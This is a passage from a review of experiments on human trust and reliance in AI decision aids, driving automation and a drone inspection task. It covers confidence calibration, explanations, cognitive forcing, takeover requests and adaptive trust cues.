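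This seems to contradict the income experiment, where people's behaviour followed the scores closely. This may be because Zhang and colleagues' participants each saw high scores on some profiles and low scores on others, while Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who saw only high scores with people who saw only low ones. People may use scores mainly to tell one case from another. If so, inflated scores would do limited harm as long as they still ranked the cases correctly, though anyone with a fixed cut-off, such as "follow it above 80%", would follow the system too often.

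Engineers can correct inflated scores, but people may not respond to the correction. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to forecast rain and another to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. The rain forecasts were off by about nine percentage points on average. A standard correction, which adjusts scores based on past outcomes, reduced the error to less than one point. The team then asked 150 people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity given each forecast, and 175 people how likely they would be to approve each loan. Each participant saw 20 cases from one of five versions of the system and learned the outcome of each.

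Calibrating the network made almost no difference. People's actions correlated about as closely with the calibrated predictions as with the uncalibrated ones, and their trust ratings didn't differ significantly.

Nizri and colleagues had expected that calibration might not be enough, because people don't take probabilities at face value. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices under risk, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A standard formula for the weight that people give to a probability p is

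w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ sets how strong the distortion is. With the value that Nizri and colleagues took from a survey of Americans, 0.71, a stated 90% has the weight of 79% and a stated 10% has the weight of 17%. Their correction runs the formula backwards. When the real chance of rain is 79%, the display should say about 90%, so that people act as if it were 79%.

In both tasks, people's actions correlated more closely with the predictions when calibration was combined with this correction than when it was used alone. Trust ratings again stayed the same. The correlation was significantly lower in another version that displayed similar probabilities but paired them with random outcomes, so participants were evidently paying attention to whether the forecasts came true.

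A closer correlation doesn't show that people decided better. If someone sensibly cancels a picnic exactly when rain is more likely than not, their decisions will correlate less closely with the forecast than those of someone whose willingness to cancel rises steadily with it. The correction also makes the displayed figures false. A user who kept a tally would find that rain followed only 79% of the 90% forecasts, and might reasonably conclude that the system was overconfident. Nizri and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Vodrahalli and colleagues that deliberately overconfident scores improved people's final accuracy. Such scores can help when people follow an aid too little, but would do harm when people already follow it too much.

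### A biased model and a misleading accuracy figure

A stated accuracy can also be wrong. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) trained two models to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever by their symptoms. One learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other from data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue, a problem called class imbalance. The second model scored 95% on its training data but only 73% on new cases in which the three diseases were about equally common. A developer who advertised the 95% figure would have overstated the model's accuracy on such cases by 22 percentage points, encouraging users to over-trust it.

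The experimenters tested how such a model combines with base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is. They told 46 people in the UK that colds are extremely common and dengue is very rare in Europe, but gave them no accuracy figures. Each person then diagnosed 60 cases with each model. The experimenters chose the cases so that both models were right exactly half the time.

With the balanced model, participants switched to correct advice in 55% of the cases where they had been wrong, and rejected wrong advice in 58% of the cases where they had been right. With the unbalanced model, the figures were 12% and 75%. The two rates add up to 1.13 for the balanced model and 0.87 for the unbalanced one, so by the check in the previous section, participants told good advice from bad slightly better than chance with the balanced model and slightly worse than chance with the unbalanced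 one.

von Felten and colleagues think that participants noticed the bias and stopped listening even when the unbalanced model was right. The instructions may have contributed. Many of that model's correct answers were probably "dengue", and participants had just read that dengue hardly occurs in Europe. Someone who rejected the advice for that reason was using the base rate sensibly, but the experiment counted it as under-reliance.

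The unbalanced model still influenced people. As the cases went on, they diagnosed dengue more often even before they saw the advice on each case. This is a problem for experiments in which people answer, see advice and answer again, because experimenters treat the first answer as what a person would have decided alone. After dozens of cases, that answer may partly reflect what the person has learned from the aid.

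### Advice from several AIs

Users can also judge an answer by whether other systems agree with it. Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports experiments with 348 people in Japan. In the main one, 260 of them judged 50 cases with advice from one, three or five AIs, predicting either incomes, speed-dating outcomes or whether defendants would reoffend. Each AI was right 70% of the time and gave a short explanation.

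Accuracy was higher with three AIs than with one on two of the tasks, rising from 70.6% to 73.7% for incomes and from a median of 64% to 68% for speed dates. For reoffending, the number of AIs made no significant difference. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. When the five split three to two, seeing their advice didn't significantly improve people's answers.

Agreement among the AIs strongly affected people's decisions. In the income task, when all three AIs gave the same correct answer, people who had been wrong switched to it in 90% of cases. When all three gave the same wrong answer, people who had been right kept their own answer in only 21% of cases. When the AIs split two to one, people switched to a correct majority in 46% of cases and kept their correct answer against a wrong majority in 60%. Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous panels as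 over-reliance caused by pressure to conform.

Following a unanimous panel of AIs can be good judgement. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a unanimous answer to a yes-or-no question is right 93% of the time, while a two-to-one majority is right only 70%. Unanimity then works like a high confidence score, and a user with no strong evidence of her own should usually accept the unanimous answer.

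Agreement among the AIs is stronger evidence that their advice is right when their errors overlap less. The advisers in this experiment were decision trees trained on samples from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some mistakes. Three copies of a single model would always agree, but their answer would still be right only 70% of the time.

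## Experiments with decision aids: explanations and forced reflection

Confidence scores don't show what led an aid to its answer, so designers often add an explanation. They hope that users who see a system's reasons will notice when those reasons are bad, and will reject the advice only in those cases. If the designers are right, people who see explanations should accept less wrong advice than people who don't, and about as much correct advice.

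In most experiments, explanations have tended to make people accept more advice, whether or not it was correct. They have helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice mainly when people could quickly check the explanations and see a flaw if the advice was wrong.

### Explanations for wrong answers also persuade

In early studies, people who saw an AI's advice with explanations did better than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked back at eight such studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that the AI alone had done even better in every one. If copying the AI is the best strategy, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people copy it more often.

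They therefore ran an experiment with an AI that was about as accurate as people working alone had been in pilot studies. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the US law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right.

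Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the program highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. For test questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for the answer or adapted one from a test-preparation book.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's answers and confidence scores 89%. This is complementary performance, in which a person and a system together decide better than either does alone. It occurred on all three tasks, but explanations did not increase it. With highlighted words, people were right on 88% of the beer reviews. Highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand made no significant difference either.

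These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and test questions, people who saw explanations for the AI's answers did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. But on book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less.

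The researchers also tried to make people more sceptical when the AI's confidence was low, by showing reasons for its top two choices. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Someone who doubts the AI's answer to a logic question still has to work out the right one.

### Unfamiliar tasks and transparent models

Whether an explanation helps may depend on how much users know about the task. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared four common types of explanation on two tasks. In one, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, something most people have some ideas about. In the other, they predicted the type of forest cover on a piece of land, which few people know much about.

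Wang and Yin tested whether each type of explanation improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise its uncertainty and supported calibrated trust. The effects differed greatly between the tasks, and on the unfamiliar one many explanations did none of the three. The tasks also differ in other ways, so expertise may not fully explain the difference in effects.

Other experiments have found no clear benefit from explanations. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), people tended to decide more accurately with an AI's predictions than without them. They could tell correct predictions from wrong ones to some extent, but explanations did not make them significantly better at it. In Zhang and colleagues' income task, the explanations that failed to help were local, meaning that each explained a single prediction.

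Showing users more of a model can make its mistakes harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate house prices using a model, and varied how many features it used and whether participants could see its internal workings. Wischnewski and colleagues report that people who got more information were worse at detecting and correcting the model's mistakes, possibly because the information overloaded them.

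*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* attributes the same result to people focusing their attention on the model's reasoning instead of the case itself. A simpler display should reduce overload, but if misplaced attention is the problem, designers would do better to point out what is unusual about a particular house.

### Making people think before they accept advice

People may also miss bad reasons because they barely read them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people would rather avoid the effort of studying every explanation, so they form a general impression of the AI and may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. The researchers borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors do this with checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

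They tested three versions:

- On demand: people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- Update: people decided first, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- Wait: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

Many experimenters use the update version to measure reliance, so their results may understate how much wrong advice people accept at work.

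For each photograph of a meal, the 199 participants had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. The simulated AI failed to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. For comparison, some participants worked without AI and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
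| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance on the AI in choosing the ingredient. A stricter measure counts people as over-relying only if they also accepted the AI's replacement. On that measure, the rate fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Even with forcing, people found the right ingredient much less often on these meals than people who had no AI to mislead them.

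Overall accuracy did not improve. Judging from the figures in the table, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the explanation immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. That loss is small, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the loss cancelled most of the gain. The three versions did not differ significantly from each other, so we can't tell from this experiment which works best.

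Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though the differences between the group averages were small. On a five-point scale, people rated the complexity of the forcing designs at 2.95, against 2.64 for the immediate explanations. Their ratings of trust and of how much they would like to use the system were slightly lower with forcing, but these differences were not statistically significant.

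The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from correlations. People who trusted and liked a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. This may be because effective designs annoy people, or because people who don't check advice have less reason to dislike the system that gives it.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people who scored low, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But when the researchers counted only the choice of ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts, so the inequality may be limited to harder decisions.

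### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think that many earlier explanations weren't worth the effort of reading. Working through an argument about a reading-comprehension question, for example, takes about as much effort as answering the question. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain by it. In a simple version of this idea, where checking always reveals the right answer, it is worth checking when

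(1 − p) × b > c

where p is the probability that the AI is right, b is the value of a correct answer and c is the cost of checking. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking gains 10 cents on average. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking gains a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother.

The researchers tested their proposal in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, suggested an exit. Its explanation was a highlighted line from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

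In small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to over-reliance, although the researchers had expected it to help in medium ones. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 cells), people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions such as "left, up, right, up" described the same path but were tedious to follow, and people who got them accepted wrong exits about as often as people with no explanation.

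Making the mistake more obvious reduced over-reliance further. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. Over-reliance also fell when the reward for a correct answer rose from one cent to 50 cents. In another experiment, people were willing to give up about two cents more of a ten-cent reward for a highlighted line than for written directions, which suggests that they valued explanations for saving effort.

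On this account, people can over-rely on an AI without over-trusting it. Someone might know exactly how often the AI is wrong and still decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Better calibrated trust would not change her behaviour, but easier checking or a larger reward might. The account could also explain why cognitive forcing works, since a person who has to wait or answer first saves less effort by accepting the AI's suggestion unchecked.

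But mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations. The highlighted line is a complete argument for the AI's answer, and a break in it proves the argument fails. Highlighted words in a hotel review show what influenced the AI, but a genuine review can contain suspicious words, so a reader can't use them to prove the AI wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to explanations of this kind. They also made sure every explanation accurately showed how the AI had reached its answer, which real systems can't guarantee.

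### Splitting advice by type of input

Designers can also show users the separate judgements behind an AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. A language model had assessed each price from the car's photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined assessment, while others also saw the two separate ones. The researchers expected people to treat disagreement between the separate assessments as a warning.

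Seeing that the partial verdicts disagreed made little difference to how often people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Seeing that they agreed raised acceptance of correct advice from 71% to 80% but reduced rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%.

The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its partial verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore didn't indicate that the advice was correct, but participants got no feedback that could have shown them this. Both partial verdicts also came from the same model, so they could have contained the same mistake.

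Participants would have been right more often if they had accepted all the AI's advice. They rejected it in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes. The most accurate group, which saw all the verdicts with explanations, was right 66.9% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone. The extra information helped this group by persuading people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were. If the AI had been less accurate than they were, the same persuasion would have made them less accurate.

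### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to estimate an average effect. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together.

The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If that spread is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the average score is 2.3 points lower.

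| Performance of people with AI | Hedges' g |
| --- | --- |
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| – when creating something, such as text | +0.19 |
| – where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |
| – where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, would have done better still. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 results, but it differed significantly from the loss on decision tasks.

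The relative skill of people and the AI made a large difference to how well they did together. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI again 73%, but together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

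In the pooled results, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected performance. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers focus less on both and more on how people and AI divide the work. Only three of the experiments they covered gave people and AI separate parts of the task, and in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions, also found that simple exchanges of this kind are the most common.

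Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions that told participants whether their answers were right. In their reanalysis, explanations were associated with a performance loss relative to the better of the human or the AI alone when participants got no such feedback (−0.31), and with a gain when they did (+0.30).

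The estimated gain is based on only 24 results, and the true gain could be zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the gain. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and their participants outperformed both the AI and unaided people. But participants who saw explanations performed about as well as those who didn't, so feedback may help people use an AI's advice without making its explanations useful.

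*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer meta-analysis that covers generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, extracted the results and pooled them. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second estimate uses only 171 of the results, because most of the experiments had not tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

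In this collection of studies, AI help improved people's performance more when the AI explained its answers. But the researchers report no such link between explanations and whether the person and AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone. This would be expected if explanations mainly persuade people to follow a more accurate AI. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, though these are correlations and the studies differed in many other ways.

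### When the AI is far better than the person

In Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the model 87%. Bansal and colleagues report that people reached 75% with the model's advice and explanations, so they would have done better to copy the model every time.

The same gap would matter more in medicine. Suppose a physician is right in 40% of very hard cases and gets advice from a system that is right in 85% of them. If their errors are unrelated, the system will be the correct one in about nine out of ten cases where only one of them is right.

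If a doctor accepts all the advice of a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time, then by the usual definition she over-relies on it in the 15% of cases where it is wrong. But if she overruled it, fewer patients would be diagnosed correctly unless she could tell which cases it had got wrong. Cognitive forcing might not help. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, it improved accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and reduced it by about five when the AI was right. If it had the same effects here, it would lower the doctor's overall accuracy, as it would with any system that is right more than about 79% of the time.

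The physician could still contribute, for example by noticing something about the patient that never reached the system, or by insisting on another test before an irreversible treatment because a wrong diagnosis would do so much harm. In those cases she would have a specific reason to doubt the advice, which a general warning against over-trust would not give her.

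## Simulator experiments with automated vehicles and drones

Drivers of self-driving cars have to monitor the car rather than accept or reject its advice. If they trust it too much, nothing goes wrong until the car meets something it can't handle, and then they may have only a few seconds to take over. If they trust it too little, they watch the road as closely as if they were driving and gain little from the automation.

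Most of these experiments simulate conditional automation, in which a car drives itself in suitable conditions, such as on a motorway, and issues a takeover request when it reaches its limits. Until then, drivers may do other things, so researchers often give them a game or a visual search task on a tablet.

### Reading trust from glances and takeovers

Drivers in these experiments receive no advice to accept or reject, so researchers measure reliance by recording how often drivers look at the road, how much of the other task they complete, whether they take over without being asked, and how quickly they respond when asked. Each measure can be affected by things other than trust. A driver may look up because the game bores her, or brake late because she was holding a phone. In *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), which was conducted outside the simulator, drivers became so absorbed in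 writing on a phone that they seemed to trust the automation, but they reported less trust as the tasks became more complicated.

In *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), 26 student drivers tapped targets on a tablet while a simulated car drove. The car asked them to take over four times: for a stopped vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a jaywalking pedestrian. Their trust in the car rose, most among those who had started with little. By the third request, these drivers had gained 1.37 points on a seven-point scale, while the others had gained 0.69. They also tapped targets faster, but their reaction times to the takeover requests did not change significantly.

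With so few drivers, the experiment could have missed a modest delay. The 90% confidence interval includes reactions up to 0.47 seconds slower at the fourth request than at the first, and a car at 100 km/h travels 13 metres in that time. Such a delay matters little when drivers get four to seven seconds' warning, but it could matter in an emergency.

The researchers describe the rise in trust as calibration, but they never varied the car's reliability. Growing trust after four requests that worked as promised could equally be the start of over-trust. Drivers who started with little trust may also have gained more partly because people with unusually low scores on one questionnaire tend to score closer to the average on the next.

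### What a simulator leaves out

In a simulator, experimenters can start a snowstorm at the same bend for every driver and choose when the car fails. They can also make the surroundings convincing. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, put the cab of a real car inside a cylindrical screen eight metres across and modelled the roads on laser scans of their university campus, which most participants knew. Eight of the 56 participants couldn't finish because of simulator sickness or technical problems.

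Participants in a simulator know that a crash won't hurt them, so they may take risks they would avoid on the road. Khastgir and colleagues tried to compensate for the missing danger with a points system. Participants could stop the car with an emergency button. They earned one point for every second of automated driving and 200 for stopping the car when the automation couldn't handle the situation. They lost 200 for stopping it unnecessarily and 10,000 for a crash.

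These rules strongly reward caution. If the car always crashes when it can't cope and nobody stops it, a participant who wants the highest score should stop the car whenever

400p − 200 > −10,000p

where p is the probability that it can't cope. That is any probability above about 2%. Someone who stops a car that is 97% likely to manage by itself looks as if she under-trusts it, but under these rules she is playing well.

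*The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) used a milder penalty. Participants played a game for a prize while the car drove, and an accident would have reduced their score to zero. The paper still lists the low risk among its limitations.

Simulator sessions are also short. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) extended their study to three days, with 50 people watching driving videos every morning and evening, but the viewers could not take control of the car. The variety of a driver's experience may matter more than the hours. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met. Someone who has taken the same motorway curve a thousand times may not know what the car does at roadworks. Simulators have an advantage here because they can present, within an hour, situations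 that a driver might not meet in a year.

### Showing drivers how sure the car is

Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested a permanent display of uncertainty in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. Some drivers saw seven bars in the instrument panel that showed the car's estimated ability to keep driving itself, and others did not. Drivers with the bars trusted the car less and took over faster, but they also spent longer on other tasks.

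That combination makes sense if drivers used the bars to judge when they could safely look away. Their trust would then have gained what Lee and See call temporal specificity, meaning that it followed the car's reliability from moment to moment. Lower trust alone would not easily explain the combination, since wary drivers should watch the road more. The bars may also have worked as an early warning, regardless of how much drivers trusted the car.

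Uncertainty displays can also raise trust. In a similar simulator experiment, a symbol that marked the automation as uncertain raised drivers' trust ratings and gave them more time before a collision when the automation failed. A change in trust doesn't by itself show that trust is calibrated, but researchers have occasionally checked how much trust was warranted. One team asked engineers how reliable an automated car would be in various scenarios, then put drivers through the same scenarios in a simulator. The drivers over-trusted the car in some scenarios and under-trusted it in others.

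Drivers can use more detail than a simple warning gives. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) found that drivers adjusted their behaviour to several levels of uncertainty. But Kunze and colleagues (2017) had pointed out that drivers have to look at a permanent display regularly to notice changes, so they may miss a change or keep interrupting what they are doing.

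A more detailed display also takes more work to read. In a simulator study of a display that showed the uncertainty of several driving functions separately, less experienced drivers benefited most, but interviews suggested that the extra workload was a major obstacle to the benefits. Wintersberger and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using odours to signal changes in reliability. Drivers can notice a smell without looking away from the road or the tablet, but smells are unlikely to convey as many as seven levels of confidence.

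### Briefing people about a car's limits

Designers can tell drivers about a system's limits before they set off, to avoid adding to their workload on the road. Khastgir and colleagues had participants sit in the passenger seat with the emergency button while the car drove two circuits of about ten minutes each. Each circuit had five hazards, such as a pedestrian suddenly changing direction or fog hiding the traffic lights. A weak version of the car could handle one of the five, and a strong version could handle four.

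Before the second circuit, 33 participants heard a briefing that gave reasons as well as warnings, for instance that the supplier had saved money on the camera and that cheap cameras struggle in fog and bright light.

| | Before the briefing | After the briefing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the weak version, out of 100 | 32.4 | 65.4 |
| Trust in the strong version, out of 100 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Needless stops per person, weak version | 0.47 | 2.67 |
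| Needless stops per person, strong version | 1.73 | 1.36 |

Khastgir and colleagues tested two versions of an automated car in a simulator, one of which could handle four times as many hazards as the other. Participants' trust in the less capable version doubled after they learned its limitations, and the researchers suggest that this briefing helped participants calibrate their trust. But the gap in trust between the two versions shrank from 22 points to five. By Lee and See's standards, this is worse resolution, because trust reflected the difference in capability less closely than before.

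The wording of the question may explain this. The researchers had told participants that trusting the system meant believing it does what its makers advertise. A car that struggled in fog was therefore behaving as advertised if participants had been told it would struggle. Their trust may have been reasonable in that sense, but it was trust in the description more than in the car's ability to cope.

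However, after the briefing, people stopped the weak car needlessly almost six times as often, which Khastgir and colleagues interpret as distrust. Given the penalty for a crash, the stops may have been good judgement. A crash also ended the circuit, so people who crashed early on their first circuit had less time for needless stops.

Another 15 participants rode in both versions without a briefing. Their trust didn't change significantly between circuits, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the rise. Some had the weak version first and others the strong one, so they also didn't detectably trust the strong version more. The sample may have been too small to reveal a real difference, or ten minutes with a car may not be enough to judge it.

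Drivers may also forget what they have read. Walker and colleagues describe an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people read the manual for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, and then used the system on ten drives over two months. They forgot the limitations they never encountered on the road. A briefing matters most for these limitations, because drivers haven't learned them from experience.

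Initial expectations can also affect behaviour after people have corrected them. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), drivers' trust ratings came to match the car's real performance regardless of what they had first expected, but their initial expectations still affected a behavioural measure of trust.

### How trust responds to a malfunction

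Kraus and colleagues measured how trust changed during a single drive. In their first experiment, 31 people sat in a simulated car that overtook other vehicles on a motorway seven times, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each manoeuvre. For 16 of them, a malfunction replaced one of these manoeuvres halfway through the drive, and the car slowed down and stopped safely at the roadside.

Before the malfunction, this group's trust rose from 5.04 to 5.69 over three manoeuvres. It fell to 5.06 afterwards, then rose to 5.74 after the next successful manoeuvre. The questionnaire may account for a little of the fall, because the researchers asked more questions at that point and trust also dipped in the other group, from 5.33 to 5.22. After all seven manoeuvres, the two groups' trust did not differ significantly.

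Takeover requests also reduced trust, although a car that recognises its limits and asks for help is working as designed and may be keeping the driver safe. Drivers regained their trust after the first request. Their trust fell again after a second request near the end of the drive, and it had not recovered when researchers last measured it, after one more stretch of automated driving.

In the second experiment, with 47 people, the researchers told some participants beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors, and described how the car would stop. These participants also practised a malfunction before the drive. The warning didn't significantly lower their initial trust. When the malfunction came, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among people without the warning and from 5.75 to 5.67 among those with it.

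The two groups had only 11 and 12 members, and Kraus and colleagues tested each group's change separately instead of comparing the changes directly. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice. The first experiment provides a little evidence on this, because everyone in it had practised a malfunction without hearing the reason, and trust still fell when another one occurred. The explanation may therefore have produced most of the effect, though the experiments differed in other ways.

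Kraus and colleagues recommend such information as an aid to calibration, but steady trust isn't necessarily better calibrated than trust that dips. Both groups may have reacted sensibly to what they knew, since the malfunction was mainly news to people who hadn't expected it. Those people had good reason to trust the car less for a while, whereas the others had little reason to change their minds.

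### Quick to fall, slow to rise

When a change in a system's reliability lasts longer, people's judgements tend to fall too far after a drop and rise too little after an improvement, as in the experiment Wischnewski and colleagues describe. According to the survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), trust can also break down after frequent failures without adequate explanations, and can be hard to regain.

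Kraus and colleagues' results only partly agree with this. One malfunction cancelled the trust drivers had built up over three manoeuvres, but a single successful manoeuvre restored it. The malfunction was brief and harmless, and the car then worked as well as before. A lasting change in performance gives people more reason to revise their opinion, and repeated or frightening failures might affect trust for longer.

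This asymmetry makes under-trust likely after a repair or a software update. A car that fails for a month and is then fixed may be safer than its owner believes, and she won't find out if she has stopped using the automation. Overreacting to a drop in reliability is usually less dangerous than underreacting. But people have to notice the drop before their trust can fall, and in the best-known drone experiment many participants behaved as if they hadn't.

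### Cues that appear only when needed

Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish static calibration, which gives every user the same information, from adaptive calibration, which responds to the individual user. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested an adaptive method with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose between using the drone's automatic inspection and looking at a photograph themselves.

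The method avoids asking people about their trust. It uses four probabilities that an inspection will be correct:

- D is the drone's real chance, and d is what the user thinks it is.
- H is the user's own real chance when inspecting by hand, and h is what she thinks it is.

Okamura and Yamada define over-trust as the user thinking the drone is better than she is when it is worse (d > h while H > D). Under-trust is the reverse (d < h while H < D). They infer what the user thinks from what she does, so if she chooses automatic inspection, they assume she thinks the drone is better. Determining which is actually better requires knowledge of the drone and the task.

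This definition ignores errors in trust that wouldn't affect the user's choice. Suppose a user expects the drone to be correct 99% of the time, when it is actually correct 90% of the time and she would be correct 80% of the time. She over-trusts it in the usual sense, but letting it do the inspection is still the better choice, so the method doesn't intervene.

In the experiment, detection worked as follows:

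1. The participant chose automatic or manual inspection.
2. If she chose automatic while people were more reliable than the drone, the program marked the choice.
3. If it had also marked at least one of her previous two choices, it showed a cue.

Someone who chose automatic, then manual, then automatic again during bad weather would therefore get a cue after the third choice. Because the cue came after the choice it concerned, it could only influence later choices.

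Participants had 8.5 minutes to inspect 22 checkpoints. They knew that people inspecting by hand were right about 75% of the time, and that the drone was usually very reliable but that its reliability depended on the weather. For the first six checkpoints after training, the weather was good and the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. Everyone could hear the storm and see that it had grown darker, and an indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

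Of 194 online participants, 78 steered the drone too far off the route to inspect enough checkpoints. That left 116 participants in five groups. One group got no cues, and the other four each got a different kind. The storm figures below cover the tenth to fifteenth checkpoints.

| Cue | Manual choices in good weather | Manual choices in the storm | Correct inspections in the storm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
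| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Message: "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without cues, people hardly changed their behaviour when the storm came, although the indicator showed the drop. All four groups with cues chose manual inspection significantly more often in the storm than in good weather, but only the group with the written message chose it significantly more often in the storm than the group without cues. That group was also better at distinguishing roads with potholes from those without. Differences in the share of correct inspections were not statistically significant.

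The gain in accuracy from the message may still be real. In the storm, people were right 86% of the time when they inspected by hand, and the drone was right half the time. Even with the message, people left 37% of the inspections to the drone, which should give an overall accuracy of about 73%, close to what this group achieved. Each person contributed only six storm inspections to the comparison, which is few for detecting a difference of this size.

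Okamura and Yamada conclude that the cues promoted trust calibration, but they never asked participants how much they trusted the drone. The most effective cue was also close to an instruction to choose differently, and some participants may have obeyed it without changing their view of the drone. The study also lost 40% of its participants, leaving between 18 and 29 in each group, which could have made the groups less comparable.

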